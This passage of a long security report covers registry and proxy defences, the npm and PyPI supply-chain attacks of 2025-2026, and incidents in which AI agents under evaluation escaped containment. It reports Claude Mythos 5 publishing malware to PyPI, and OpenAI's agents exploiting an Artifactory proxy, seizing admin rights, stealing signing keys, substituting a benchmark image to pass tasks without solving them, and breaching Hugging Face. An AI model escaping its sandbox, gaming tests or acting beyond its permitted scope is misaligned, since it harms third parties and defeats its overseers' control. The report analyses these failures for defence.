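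The Hub uses a program called TruffleHog to search every new or changed file for passwords and tokens. When it confirms a secret, Hugging Face emails the user. But the token may remain valid until the user reads the email and cancels the token, and an attacker can run the same kind of search.

Limiting what each token can do reduces the damage from a leak. Hugging Face's fine-grained tokens can restrict access to particular repositories and actions. In an example from Hugging Face, a company's application needs one gated model, so a member of the company requests access and creates a token that can only read that model. If the token leaks, the thief can read that model but can't read the company's private models or publish anything. Using a separate token for each application also lets the company revoke one token without breaking the other applications.

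Since July 2026, users have been able to choose ready-made sets of token permissions, such as read-only, instead of selecting each permission (Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026)). According to Hugging Face, organisation administrators can list all tokens with access to their organisation and look for ones that are unused, old or too powerful. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced in June that automated build systems could publish with short-lived credentials instead of stored tokens, as on PyPI and npm.

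### What a proxy adds

Users can ignore the Hub's warning about a model, but a proxy can block the download. JFrog describes its Xray scanner for Hugging Face models in *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. Running a different scanner from the Hub's is worthwhile because each misses different files. If the Hub and the proxy both rely on JFrog's scanner, the extra scan will probably add little.

Cloudsmith, which sells a competing proxy, offers a rule that blocks any model Hugging Face hasn't marked as safe (Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*). The rule is simple, but it repeats any mistakes in Hugging Face's labels. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, so the rule would have blocked the other 39%, most of them probably harmless. It would also have allowed both malicious files that were labeled "Safe"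 in the test by Digregorio and colleagues. A company could reduce both kinds of error by accepting safetensors files and sending every other format for review.

Caching helps with pinned models, because the proxy can keep serving an approved revision after the owner deletes it or a stranger takes over the name. But if clients request the main branch, the proxy may fetch the stranger's version and distribute it to everyone. As with packages, the cache can also keep a malicious model after the Hub removes it, so administrators should rescan cached models when their scanner improves.

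If a team needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, one person can load it on an isolated machine with no stored credentials and convert the weights to safetensors. The team can then put the converted copy in a local repository on the proxy, so nobody else has to load the original.

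## 2023 to 2026: Securing who can publish to public registries

Package maintainers on PyPI and npm face the same risk from stolen credentials as model publishers on Hugging Face. Since 2023, both package registries have been moving publishers away from passwords and stored tokens.

### Second factors, and why build servers got around them

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024. The second factor is often a six-digit code from a phone app, which an attacker can steal with a fake login page that collects the password and code and passes both to the real site before the code expires. In September 2025, an attacker did this to a maintainer of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week.

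A hardware key stops this trick because its response depends on the address of the site in the browser, so a response made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. PyPI recommends these keys but doesn't require them.

Two-factor authentication is also designed for a person logging in. Many projects release new versions from a build server, where nobody is present to complete the second step, so maintainers gave the server an access token instead. These tokens can leak, just as Hugging Face's can, and anyone who steals one can use it without the password or second factor. azu (2025) notes in *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する* that the tokens often permit more than the job needs.

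### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a credential that the registry issues for a single release. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm made it generally available on 31 July 2025.

Suppose the maintainers of a Python library called sunchart keep their code on GitHub and build releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

1. An owner of sunchart tells PyPI which build process may publish it, by giving the GitHub account, the repository and the workflow file, which is the script that GitHub Actions follows. This happens once.
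2. At release time, GitHub Actions runs the workflow, which requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short text, signed with GitHub's private key, that states which repository and workflow are running and that the token is meant for PyPI.
3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, then compares the repository and workflow with the owner's entry from step 1.
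4. If everything matches, PyPI returns an upload credential that works only for sunchart and only for 15 minutes.
5. The workflow uploads the files, and the credential soon expires.

Someone who finds the credential in a log the next day can't use it. But an attacker who can change the workflow, or the code it builds, doesn't need to steal a credential, because PyPI will accept the workflow's genuine identity token.

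The comparison in step 3 can also fail if it checks only names. If an owner renames or deletes a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository, much as with abandoned model names on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes this weakness in npm's version of trusted publishing.

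npm's fix, according to Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, is to cancel any configuration that hasn't produced a successful release within 48 hours of its creation. The first release presumably lets npm tie the configuration to the repository's permanent ID instead of its name. PyPI avoids much of the problem by recording the GitHub owner's account number from the start.

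### What a provenance attestation proves

The build service can use the same identity to sign a provenance attestation, a statement of the file's hash, source repository and build workflow. The signing key lasts only minutes, so there is no long-term key to steal. A public append-only log, similar to Go's checksum database, records the signature.

A valid attestation proves that a particular build process produced a specific file. Someone who steals an upload token and builds malware on a laptop can't produce an attestation for the project's real repository. If a project normally publishes attestations and a new release has none, users have reason to be suspicious.

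The attestation doesn't prove that the source code is harmless or that the maintainers wanted the release. An attacker who inserts malicious code into the repository, or into a tool that runs during the build, gets a valid attestation for the result. Users therefore have to check which repository and workflow an attestation lists, but the build could have been attacked even if both are correct.

### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

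In mid-September 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. When someone installed an infected package, its install script searched the machine for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm token, the worm published infected versions of other packages that the token's owner maintained. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

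A second version of the worm appeared on 24 November. It ran before installation instead of after, so it could steal credentials even if the installation failed. The security company Datadog counted 796 infected packages. Another company, Wiz, found more than 25,000 GitHub repositories that the worm had created to hold stolen data. These repositories were public, so other criminals could take the credentials too.

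The worm couldn't have spread through maintainers who had adopted trusted publishing and deleted their old tokens. Two-factor login didn't stop it, because it used tokens that work without a login. Attestations wouldn't have stopped it either, since npm installs packages that have none.

Trusted publishing can slow a worm even if many maintainers don't use it. The worm keeps growing only if each infected maintainer infects more than one other on average. If that average were 1.5, a number chosen only for illustration, the worm would die out once more than a third of maintainers had no stored token. A few maintainers of very popular packages matter much more than the rest, but each maintainer who deletes a token also protects people who haven't.

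### March 2026: LiteLLM and telnyx

The attackers who hijacked LiteLLM and telnyx in March 2026 started with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how a group called TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to release a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags for the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. A project that referred to one of those tags could get the malicious code without changing anything.

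LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build, and the attackers got a token for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM lists a shared build environment as one of the causes. The scanner could presumably read credentials that only the release step needed.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reported two and a half hours. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because the versions were uploaded to its service. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

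Trusted publishing would have left no stored PyPI token to steal. It helps only if the scanner runs in a separate job from the upload, because malware inside the upload job can request its own credential. Pinning the Trivy add-on to a full commit identifier would have blocked the altered tags. Two-factor login would not have stopped the attackers once they had the token.

### May 2026: Mini Shai-Hulud

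LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* includes a notice about Mini Shai-Hulud, a coordinated attack that the security company Aikido discovered on 11 May 2026. The attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for the French company Mistral's AI models.

The malware in mistralai ran when a program imported the library, not during installation, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. Users were safe if they had pinned an earlier version or were waiting a few days before accepting new ones.

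### October 2026: malware from LiteLLM's own release process

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on container images. On 21 October, the new process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token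 to obtain tokens for two engineers.

The attacker couldn't get approval for a change to the release repository, so they used the owner's token to override its restrictions. The release process then took its code from a repository under the attacker's control, whose account name differed from the real one by a single hyphen (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The signature and provenance looked correct because LiteLLM's real process had built the release. An attestation identifies the workflow that ran, but the workflow may have fetched its code from somewhere else.

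LiteLLM normally required a final human approval for releases, given from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the team had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The release went online at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release by 13:23. Malicious container images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud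 credentials.

Revoking the key in May would have blocked this route. Trusted publishing didn't help, because GitHub confirmed only the identity of the workflow, which the attacker controlled. Two-factor login didn't help either, because GitHub had checked the second factor before issuing the owner's token and didn't check it again.

An approval step at the package registry, outside GitHub, would have been much harder to bypass. PyPI recommends requiring a reviewer through GitHub's own settings. That helps against an attacker with one engineer's token, but an attacker with an organisation owner's token can change the settings.

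### November 2026: Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that both versions stole credentials every time Python started, even if no program used the package.

PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which stayed up for eight minutes. Quarantining the first version evidently hadn't removed the attacker's ability to publish. If PyPI had blocked all uploads to the project until it had confirmed who was in control, the second version would not have appeared. This would also delay genuine maintainers trying to release a clean version.

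The number of installations isn't known. Aikido puts the package's normal traffic at about 190,000 downloads a month, or 4.4 a minute, which would give roughly 170 downloads in those 39 minutes, though traffic varies during the day. Pinning an earlier version or waiting a day to install the new one would have protected users, but blocking install scripts would not have stopped malware that runs whenever Python starts.

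### The rules in late 2026

npm has changed its rules more than PyPI since Shai-Hulud. In December 2025, it revoked all its "classic" tokens, an older kind that never expired, and limited the life of new tokens that can publish to 90 days. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, present GitHub's later changes as a way to disrupt attack techniques and limit their damage.

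Staged publishing is probably the most useful of these changes. The build server submits a new version to npm, which holds it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who controls only the build process can submit malware but can't release it. This adds little protection if the maintainer approves every request without reviewing it.

In September, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can submit versions but can't release them. These tokens can still move labels such as "latest", which tells npm which version to install by default. Someone who stole one could therefore point "latest" at an old version with a known flaw, much as a malicious mirror could in a replay attack.

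Until 30 September, maintainers who used trusted publishing still needed a stored token to move npm's dist-tag labels. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a permission, off by default, that lets trusted publishing's short-lived credential move them too.

Staging remains optional, and some tokens can still publish directly without a second factor. npm plans to end this in January 2027.

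npm also changed what happens on the user's machine. Version 12 of its installer, which Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, dates to 8 July, no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the list of approved packages belongs in the project's own files, so the whole team shares it. This would have blocked the way Shai-Hulud started, but a malicious package can still run its code when a program uses it.

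PyPI still allows long-lived tokens. It accepts trusted publishing from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. PyPI's review of 2025 gives these adoption figures:

| Measure | PyPI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Projects using trusted publishing | More than 50,000 |
| File uploads through trusted publishing | More than 20% |
| Uploads with an attestation | 17% |
| Active users with a phishing-resistant second factor | More than 52% |

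Those 50,000 projects are about 7% of PyPI's 700,000. The share of uploads is a better measure of protection because many of the other projects no longer release anything, but nearly four in five uploads still used another method. Most uploads had no attestation, so an installer that rejected every file without one would have blocked most new releases.

### A malicious package from an AI model under test

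In July 2026, a malicious package on PyPI came from an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access.

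The model found a document telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It planned to publish malware under that name and wait for the company's simulated computers to install it, a method close to Birsan's dependency confusion test. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account and succeeded with an address from a free email provider. It then published three versions of the package.

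Fifteen real systems installed the package. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials during installation, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

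Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, used PyPI's public records to identify the package as mlflow-ui. The records show that it appeared on 18 July and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, faster than Anthropic's account suggests. Hakan also found 19 pip downloads that day, which is compatible with 15 systems because one machine can download several versions.

Anthropic's July account credits PyPI's security systems with removing the malware, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted it and warned of it. Both could be right if the expert's warning triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, as warnings about telnyx did.

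Anthropic first described the case as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that the model believed it was in a simulation. It revised this view in September. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its actions reckless. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic has since tightened its test environments.

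### What a registry can do about a new account

Most publishing controls protect an account from outsiders, so they don't help when the account's owner is the attacker. Mythos 5 could publish on PyPI despite the two-factor rule. An attacker can also set up trusted publishing from their own repository, and an attestation would then correctly identify that repository.

Stricter registration can slow such an attacker down. PyPI blocks some disposable email providers. About 1,300 of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 session came between the decision to publish and the first upload. But delay is a weak defence against software that can keep trying for many hours. Requiring proof of identity would be a stronger barrier, though it would put off volunteers and could push criminals towards stealing established accounts.

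PyPI could also review new projects before release, but it gets 700 to 800 of them a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 750 projects would take 125 hours, which would require about 16 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. This estimate doesn't include new versions of existing projects.

It would be more practical to apply Paterson's upload queue only to new accounts and hold their packages for a day. This would harm few people, because hardly anyone depends on a package less than a day old. But the delay wouldn't have protected the company whose database Mythos 5 entered, because that company's own scanner ran the malware. Anyone who installs unknown packages to test them should use a machine that holds no valuable credentials and has tightly limited outbound access.

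### How quickly PyPI removes malicious releases

PyPI acted within four hours in each of these cases from 2026.

| Release | Time from upload to quarantine | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 |
| telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min | Not reported |
| mlflow-ui, July | 18 min according to Hakan, up to an hour according to Anthropic | 19 with pip |
| LiteLLM, October | About 1 h 45 min | About 49,000 |
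| agent-framework 1.26.1, November | 31 min | Not reported |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November | 8 min | Not reported |

The later removals were faster, but six releases are too few to establish a trend. All six also attracted attention, whereas obscure malware has stayed on PyPI for years. As on Hugging Face, download counts don't show how many people the malware harmed.

Faster removal helps much less when a package is popular. The malicious LiteLLM release in October averaged about 470 downloads a minute. If PyPI had quarantined it after 31 minutes, as it did with agent-framework, people would still have downloaded it about 14,600 times. If PyPI had taken eight minutes, they would have downloaded it nearly 3,800 times.

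## April to July 2026: How OpenAI's package proxy became a route to the internet

A misconfigured test environment let Claude Mythos 5 reach PyPI. In July 2026, OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet connection, but its models reached the internet through the Artifactory server that supplied their packages. The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

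### How the containers got their packages

OpenAI gave each model training or testing run its own container, an isolated environment in which a program can access only its own files and processes. An agent, a model that runs commands by itself to complete a task, could have a command line, Python and a way to install packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company controlled network access separately from the container. Some runs had no web access, while others could get web content through WebCache, a service that applied central rules.

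Packages came from Artifactory, which OpenAI ran itself instead of using JFrog's cloud service. A container could connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory could connect to the internet. Many training and test runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

The arrangement looked safe because network controls stopped the containers from connecting to outside servers, which anyone could test by trying to open a website from inside one. All package requests went to a single internal server, where OpenAI could control them. Many companies route their developers' package requests the same way, often with looser network limits. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" when it disclosed the incident on 21 July.

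The design relied on Artifactory doing only what its administrators had set it up to do, which was to supply packages. If a client could make it do something else, blocking the containers' own connections wouldn't help, because the traffic would use two permitted connections, one from the container to Artifactory and another from Artifactory to the outside. Every container's isolation therefore depended on the code of a product that handles dozens of package formats.

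The shared credential made this riskier because it let agents write files to the server without exploiting a flaw, which a client that only installs packages doesn't need to do. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to "an upload credential left behind", although OpenAI's timeline calls it a reader credential. Sharing the credential also made it harder to trace a request to a single run, and OpenAI had wanted its network controls to make such tracing possible.

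### From a stray file to administrator rights

On 20 April, an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the earliest such write that OpenAI has found. OpenAI doesn't explain what the file was for. The model that led the later attack probably didn't write it, because Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of that model's testing to 7 May. Machines that only install packages should never upload anything, so an alert on uploads from them would have been easy to set up and would probably have produced few false alarms.

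On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that required Google Drive files it had no way to reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory send a request on its behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF), but failed. On 26 May, other agents succeeded.

OpenAI's timeline describes the 26 May request as a way to reach any outside host, but lists the first request to an arbitrary destination under 4 June. Whichever date is right, agents had a route to the internet more than a month before they broke into Hugging Face.

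Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no attempt to close the route at that point. If the company had traced the access to a flaw in Artifactory and reported it, JFrog could have started on a fix about six weeks earlier.

WebCache allowed writes as well as reads. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run used it to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that users had leaked. OpenAI has found no link between those writes and the July breach.

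On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym became administrators of Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in an old feature for renewing access tokens. They submitted a forged token with administrator rights, and Artifactory failed to reject its invalid signature and issued a valid token with the same rights.

Within 22 minutes, the agents had created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they were running their own commands on the server through a plugin, a script that adds functions to Artifactory. Artifactory lets administrators install plugins, so the agents didn't need to exploit another flaw.

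### The alert of 27 June

The day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, and it continued.

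OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses. The target was a clearer sign of a problem than the probing itself, because ExploitGym gives agents practice systems to attack and Artifactory was not one of them.

The responders had seen agents using Artifactory to exchange information, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know this on 5 and 6 July. Those leaders then had to decide whether a repaired server was safe to use.

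Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says its newer monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this assessment.

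### The outage and the rebuild

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. The agents had held administrator rights for about nine days.

OpenAI discovered the break-in because the agents overloaded Artifactory, not because of the earlier alert. If the agents had sent fewer requests, Artifactory might have stayed up and the evaluation might have gone on much longer.

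OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's timeline records the security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and a rebuilt server in use at 01:16 the next morning. The company reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

The repair seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the server had been running for just under 47 hours, agents reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, an open-source browser project.

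JFrog says that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This makes sense only if JFrog is counting from the outage, since the agents had been administrators since 26 June. "Fully patched" also covers only the flaws that someone has reported.

The table sets out what each change achieved.

| Change on 5 and 6 July | What it stopped | What remained possible |
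|---|---|---|
| Blocking the token-renewal feature | The agents' known way of becoming administrators | Becoming administrators through another flaw, as on 13 July |
| Removing the shared credential from new runs | Logging in with that credential | Getting access tokens from the server without logging in |
| Restricting the types of request agents could send | Probably the three failed attempts on 6 July | Other requests that made the server contact outside addresses |
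| Rebuilding the server | Use of the old accounts and plugins | Connecting from the containers to a server with internet access |

The rebuild fixed the flaw that OpenAI knew about. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year but failed to turn these into administrator rights. They didn't need those rights to get out, because the new server was still reachable from the containers, was still connected to the internet, and had another flaw in the way it fetched files.

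OpenAI describes this as a separate zero-day, a flaw exploited before a fix exists. Its report doesn't give a CVE number for it.

In another event on 9 July, an agent broke out of its test container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet, so the agent got out by exploiting Artifactory instead. The weakness was that the network controls didn't cover what Artifactory could be made to fetch.

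By 12 July, agents were using Artifactory to download large files, including a private 731 MB dataset from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report mentions no alert at the time. Package proxies routinely handle files of that size, so the volume alone may not have looked suspicious. The destination should have been easier to recognise as suspicious, at least when agents sent requests to sites that host no packages.

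### Code execution on 13 July

On 13 July, agents took over Artifactory for the second time. They put a malicious Ruby package in an outside storage account and got Artifactory to fetch and cache it. Artifactory then rebuilt objects from the package's data before checking that they were safe. This flaw, called unsafe deserialization, let the agents run code on the server. Stepankin had warned that Nexus could be attacked through the same upstream route.

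The agents also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens. Anyone who holds such a key can make new administrator tokens until the owner replaces it, even if the owner deletes suspicious accounts. On 19 July, before OpenAI knew about the theft, agents using a different internal model found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read and used it to become administrators again.

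### The substituted container image

Agents also tried to use Artifactory's cache against OpenAI's own tests. Artifactory caches container images, the sets of files from which a machine starts containers, as well as packages. Starting on 9 July, agents published their own image to the outside storage account and made Artifactory store it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

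As with CVE-2024-6915, the cache-poisoning flaw that Stepankin found, Artifactory interpreted one request differently when storing the image and when fetching it.

The agents wanted a practice target to start from their image so that they would control the target and could complete the task without solving it as intended. If the test system had created or restarted such a target, it could have downloaded and run the image automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache succeeded but found no evidence that any other run downloaded or executed the image.

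The finding is reassuring, but it depends on complete download records, and agents had administrator rights on the server from 13 July. Hash pinning would have been a better safeguard than good timing, because the test system would have rejected the substitute if it had requested the CyberGym image by its hash and checked the result.

OpenAI identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-66384. JFrog's summary mentions only that a logged-in user could write data outside the intended cache location, so few administrators would guess that the flaw could be used to replace a trusted image. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives it a medium score of 5.3 and credits the discovery to Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI. JFrog had rated the 2024 flaw critical. The newer flaw may have scored lower partly because it requires a login and is harder to exploit.

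For the other flaws, the link to JFrog's advisories is weaker.

| First known use | What the flaw let agents do | JFrog's advisory | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Send outside requests through Artifactory | Not identified | Several published SSRF flaws could fit |
| 26 June | Become administrators | Probably CVE-2026-65616 | Both descriptions involve a failed signature check when renewing a token |
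| 8 July | Send outside requests after the rebuild | Not identified | Several published SSRF flaws could fit |
| 9 July | Substitute a container image in the cache | CVE-2026-66384 | OpenAI gives this number |
| 13 July | Run code on the server | Probably CVE-2026-65617 | Both descriptions involve deserialization of package data |

### The alert of 19 July and the removal of Artifactory

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by Artifactory's identities. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

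Agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems during those hours. At 14:43, they were using stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including Artifactory's master keys. By 15:59, they had used a publicly known Linux flaw to take full control of a machine running Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, which partly attributes the agents' further progress to service accounts with too many permissions. A routine Linux update and narrower permissions would have made both steps harder, whatever flaws Artifactory had.

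On 20 July, responders removed 22 model-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had been using. The same day, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the breach at Hugging Face. It first denied all containers outbound access and blocked their access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the environment.

OpenAI's first public account said the models exploited the package proxy and then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. But the August report shows agents getting outside access through the proxy from 8 July, while the takeover of the underlying machine came on 19 July, after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. The agents didn't have to find another machine with internet access because Artifactory already had it.

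### A zero-day or an unsafe design

OpenAI's early statements emphasised the zero-day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that the company first named Artifactory on 28 July, a week after admitting that its models were responsible. JFrog concludes that vendors have to fix flaws faster, a conclusion that reflects well on JFrog because it had just fixed several quickly. It also accepts that agents call for "extra layers of defense".

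The design was arguably reasonable. JFrog did not know about the flaws, and the network controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July. Few companies plan for an attacker with this much computing power. According to JFrog, the full chain of events took three million GPU hours, equivalent to one GPU running for about 340 years.

OpenAI had also considered the risk of escapes. The Stack describes a talk on 1 July in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of its machine. He recommended microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate a program from the host more strongly than containers do. But stronger isolation doesn't help much if the agent is allowed to send requests to a vulnerable server outside the microVM.

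Critics blamed the design from the start. Сизов (2026), in *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Dan Guido, the founder of Trail of Bits, called the incident a containment failure with the safety features switched off. The article argues that security specialists expect software to have flaws, so the mistake was to connect a supposedly isolated environment to a package service at all. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, makes a similar case after reading OpenAI's full report, calling it "just bad design" to isolate agents from one another and then give them all access to one shared component with a network connection.

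Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had no need for a caching proxy. He suggested that they instead ask people or other agents outside the environment for packages, which would then appear in a read-only store. This would remove the route through the proxy, but it would slow down agents that discover what they need only partway through a task. Some experts Alspach interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* go further and suggest that the most capable models may need test environments without any outside connection.

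Later evidence shows that OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which doesn't support Keirstead's suspicion that nobody was monitoring the environment. People looked at the activity after the first alert and let it continue, so WeLiveSecurity comes closer in calling the incident a human failure to control the agents.

The critics have the stronger case on the design. Agents got outside access through Artifactory in May and again within 47 hours of the rebuild, whereas fixing a single zero-day in an otherwise sound system should have restored the isolation. They became administrators through two unrelated flaws. The test was also meant to find out how well models could exploit software, so it made little sense to rely on them not finding an exploitable flaw in the one server they could all reach.

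The same design is reasonable for a company whose developers can browse the web anyway, but it was unsafe for code that had to stay off the internet. By August, OpenAI had largely accepted this, conceding in its report that blocking direct internet access was not enough when the containers could reach and exploit shared services that were themselves connected to the internet.

A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only approved registries might have limited the damage without removing the proxy. It would have blocked the connection to the Chromium bug tracker, but it might not have protected Hugging Face if OpenAI had approved the Hub as an upstream for models.

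## July 2026: The breach of Hugging Face and what it changed

A public hub has to expect attacks from any network because it can't control which systems connect to it. Hugging Face also does more with uploaded files than a package registry such as PyPI, which mostly stores and serves them. When someone uploads a dataset, the Hub shows the first rows on a web page, converts the data and makes it searchable. Programs called workers do this on Hugging Face's own servers, so anyone who can upload a dataset can choose what those programs read.

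*Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) argues that a company that processes outside data needs the same controls it would use for a build server. Hugging Face's data-processing workers weren't meant to run code from datasets, but two flaws let OpenAI's agents read a worker's private files and then run commands on it. The agents were looking for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the attack. The summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face later corrected its description of the duration, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent two and a half of those inside Hugging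 Face's systems.

### Fourteen tokens with write access

On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on the Hub. They belonged to Hugging Face users whose accounts could publish, and the agent passed the tokens to agents in other test runs.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain whether the search for leaked tokens missed these 14 or their owners hadn't acted on the Hub's emails. Hugging Face could solve the second problem by cancelling confirmed tokens automatically, but that would break any program still using them.

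Token scope should have been the first boundary, because an agent can't upload a dataset with a token that only reads one model. But narrower tokens would probably only have slowed these agents, since anyone with an account can create a dataset. Opening an account is hard for an AI model. Claude Mythos 5 had trouble opening one on PyPI, but it eventually succeeded.

### Workers that held production credentials

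At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings referred to files on the disk of whichever worker opened it. Three minutes later, a worker opened the dataset and returned the files' contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

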